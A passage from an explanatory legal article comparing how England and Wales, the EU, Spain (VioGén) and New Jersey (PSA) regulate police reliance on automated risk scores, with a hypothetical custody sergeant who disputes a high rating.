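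A police force has to give a person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. But the force can leave out these safeguards if it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It then has to reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the suspect may never know about the original decision or the reconsideration.

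In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the parallel change for organisations outside law enforcement as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". That description also fits the police rules, except where sensitive data are involved. EU states still have to start from a ban.

A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act doesn't specify how long an official must spend on it or what they must read. Ministers may settle particular cases by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval. The data protection regulator, the ICO, began consulting on guidance on the new rules in March 2026. That June, it updated its guide for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), to confirm that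 all the data protection changes were in force.

The EU court decided SCHUFA after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it. A judge who did so might ask how strongly the officer drew on the score, which is similar to asking whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

### One officer who thinks the score is too high

In a hypothetical case, a sergeant has arrested a man for threatening a neighbour, and a tool rates the man high risk. The sergeant thinks the rating is too high, having spoken to the man's sister, who lives 200 miles away and will take him in. In the Spanish version of the case, the victim is the man's former wife, so that VioGén applies.

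| Place | May the sergeant depart? | Must he give reasons? | Can the man contest the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Yes, by seeking a summons | He needs one if the score creates a presumption in favour of a warrant | Yes, at the hearing if he goes to jail |
| Spain | No, he must wait for a later assessment | Does not arise | He can seek correction of wrong data; beyond that, unclear |
| EU states generally | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Some rights if the decision was solely automated |
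| England and Wales | Yes | For detention, yes; no general duty for release | Special rights only without meaningful human involvement |

Unlike Eric Loomis, the man in New Jersey can have his lawyer recalculate his score, because the PSA's factors and points are public. But he may already have been taken to jail by the time his lawyer gets an error corrected, because the police officer and whoever approves the warrant see the score first.

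Spain's rule clearly bars a police sergeant from lowering a man's VioGén-2 risk level, but it is much less clear whether the man can challenge that level. He could argue that the decision is solely automated because police can't lower the level. He would also have to show that the level significantly affected him, which is difficult when its main purpose is to protect someone else. From December 2027, he might add that the AI Act requires the people overseeing a system to be able to override its output in either direction. The ministry could reply that VioGén-2 doesn't use machine learning and isn't an AI system.

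In England, a suspect has a stronger claim under the Data Protection Act if a sergeant accepts his risk score without looking into the case, even though the decision is worse. The special right to contest an automated decision does not apply when an official is meaningfully involved, as a sergeant plainly is if he reads the file and phones the suspect's sister before deciding to detain him. The suspect can still ask the force to correct inaccurate data, and magistrates will look at bail afresh if the police charge him and keep him in custody.

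English law is clearest about a custody sergeant who disagrees with a high risk score but detains the man anyway to protect himself from criticism. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a custody officer may keep a charged person in detention only on listed grounds, such as reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to prevent an offence, and must record the grounds in writing. Fear of criticism is not a listed ground. If the sergeant thinks the man can safely be released to his sister's home, detaining him because of the score alone would probably be unlawful. However, the Act requires written grounds for detention, while the sergeant probably fears being questioned after a release.
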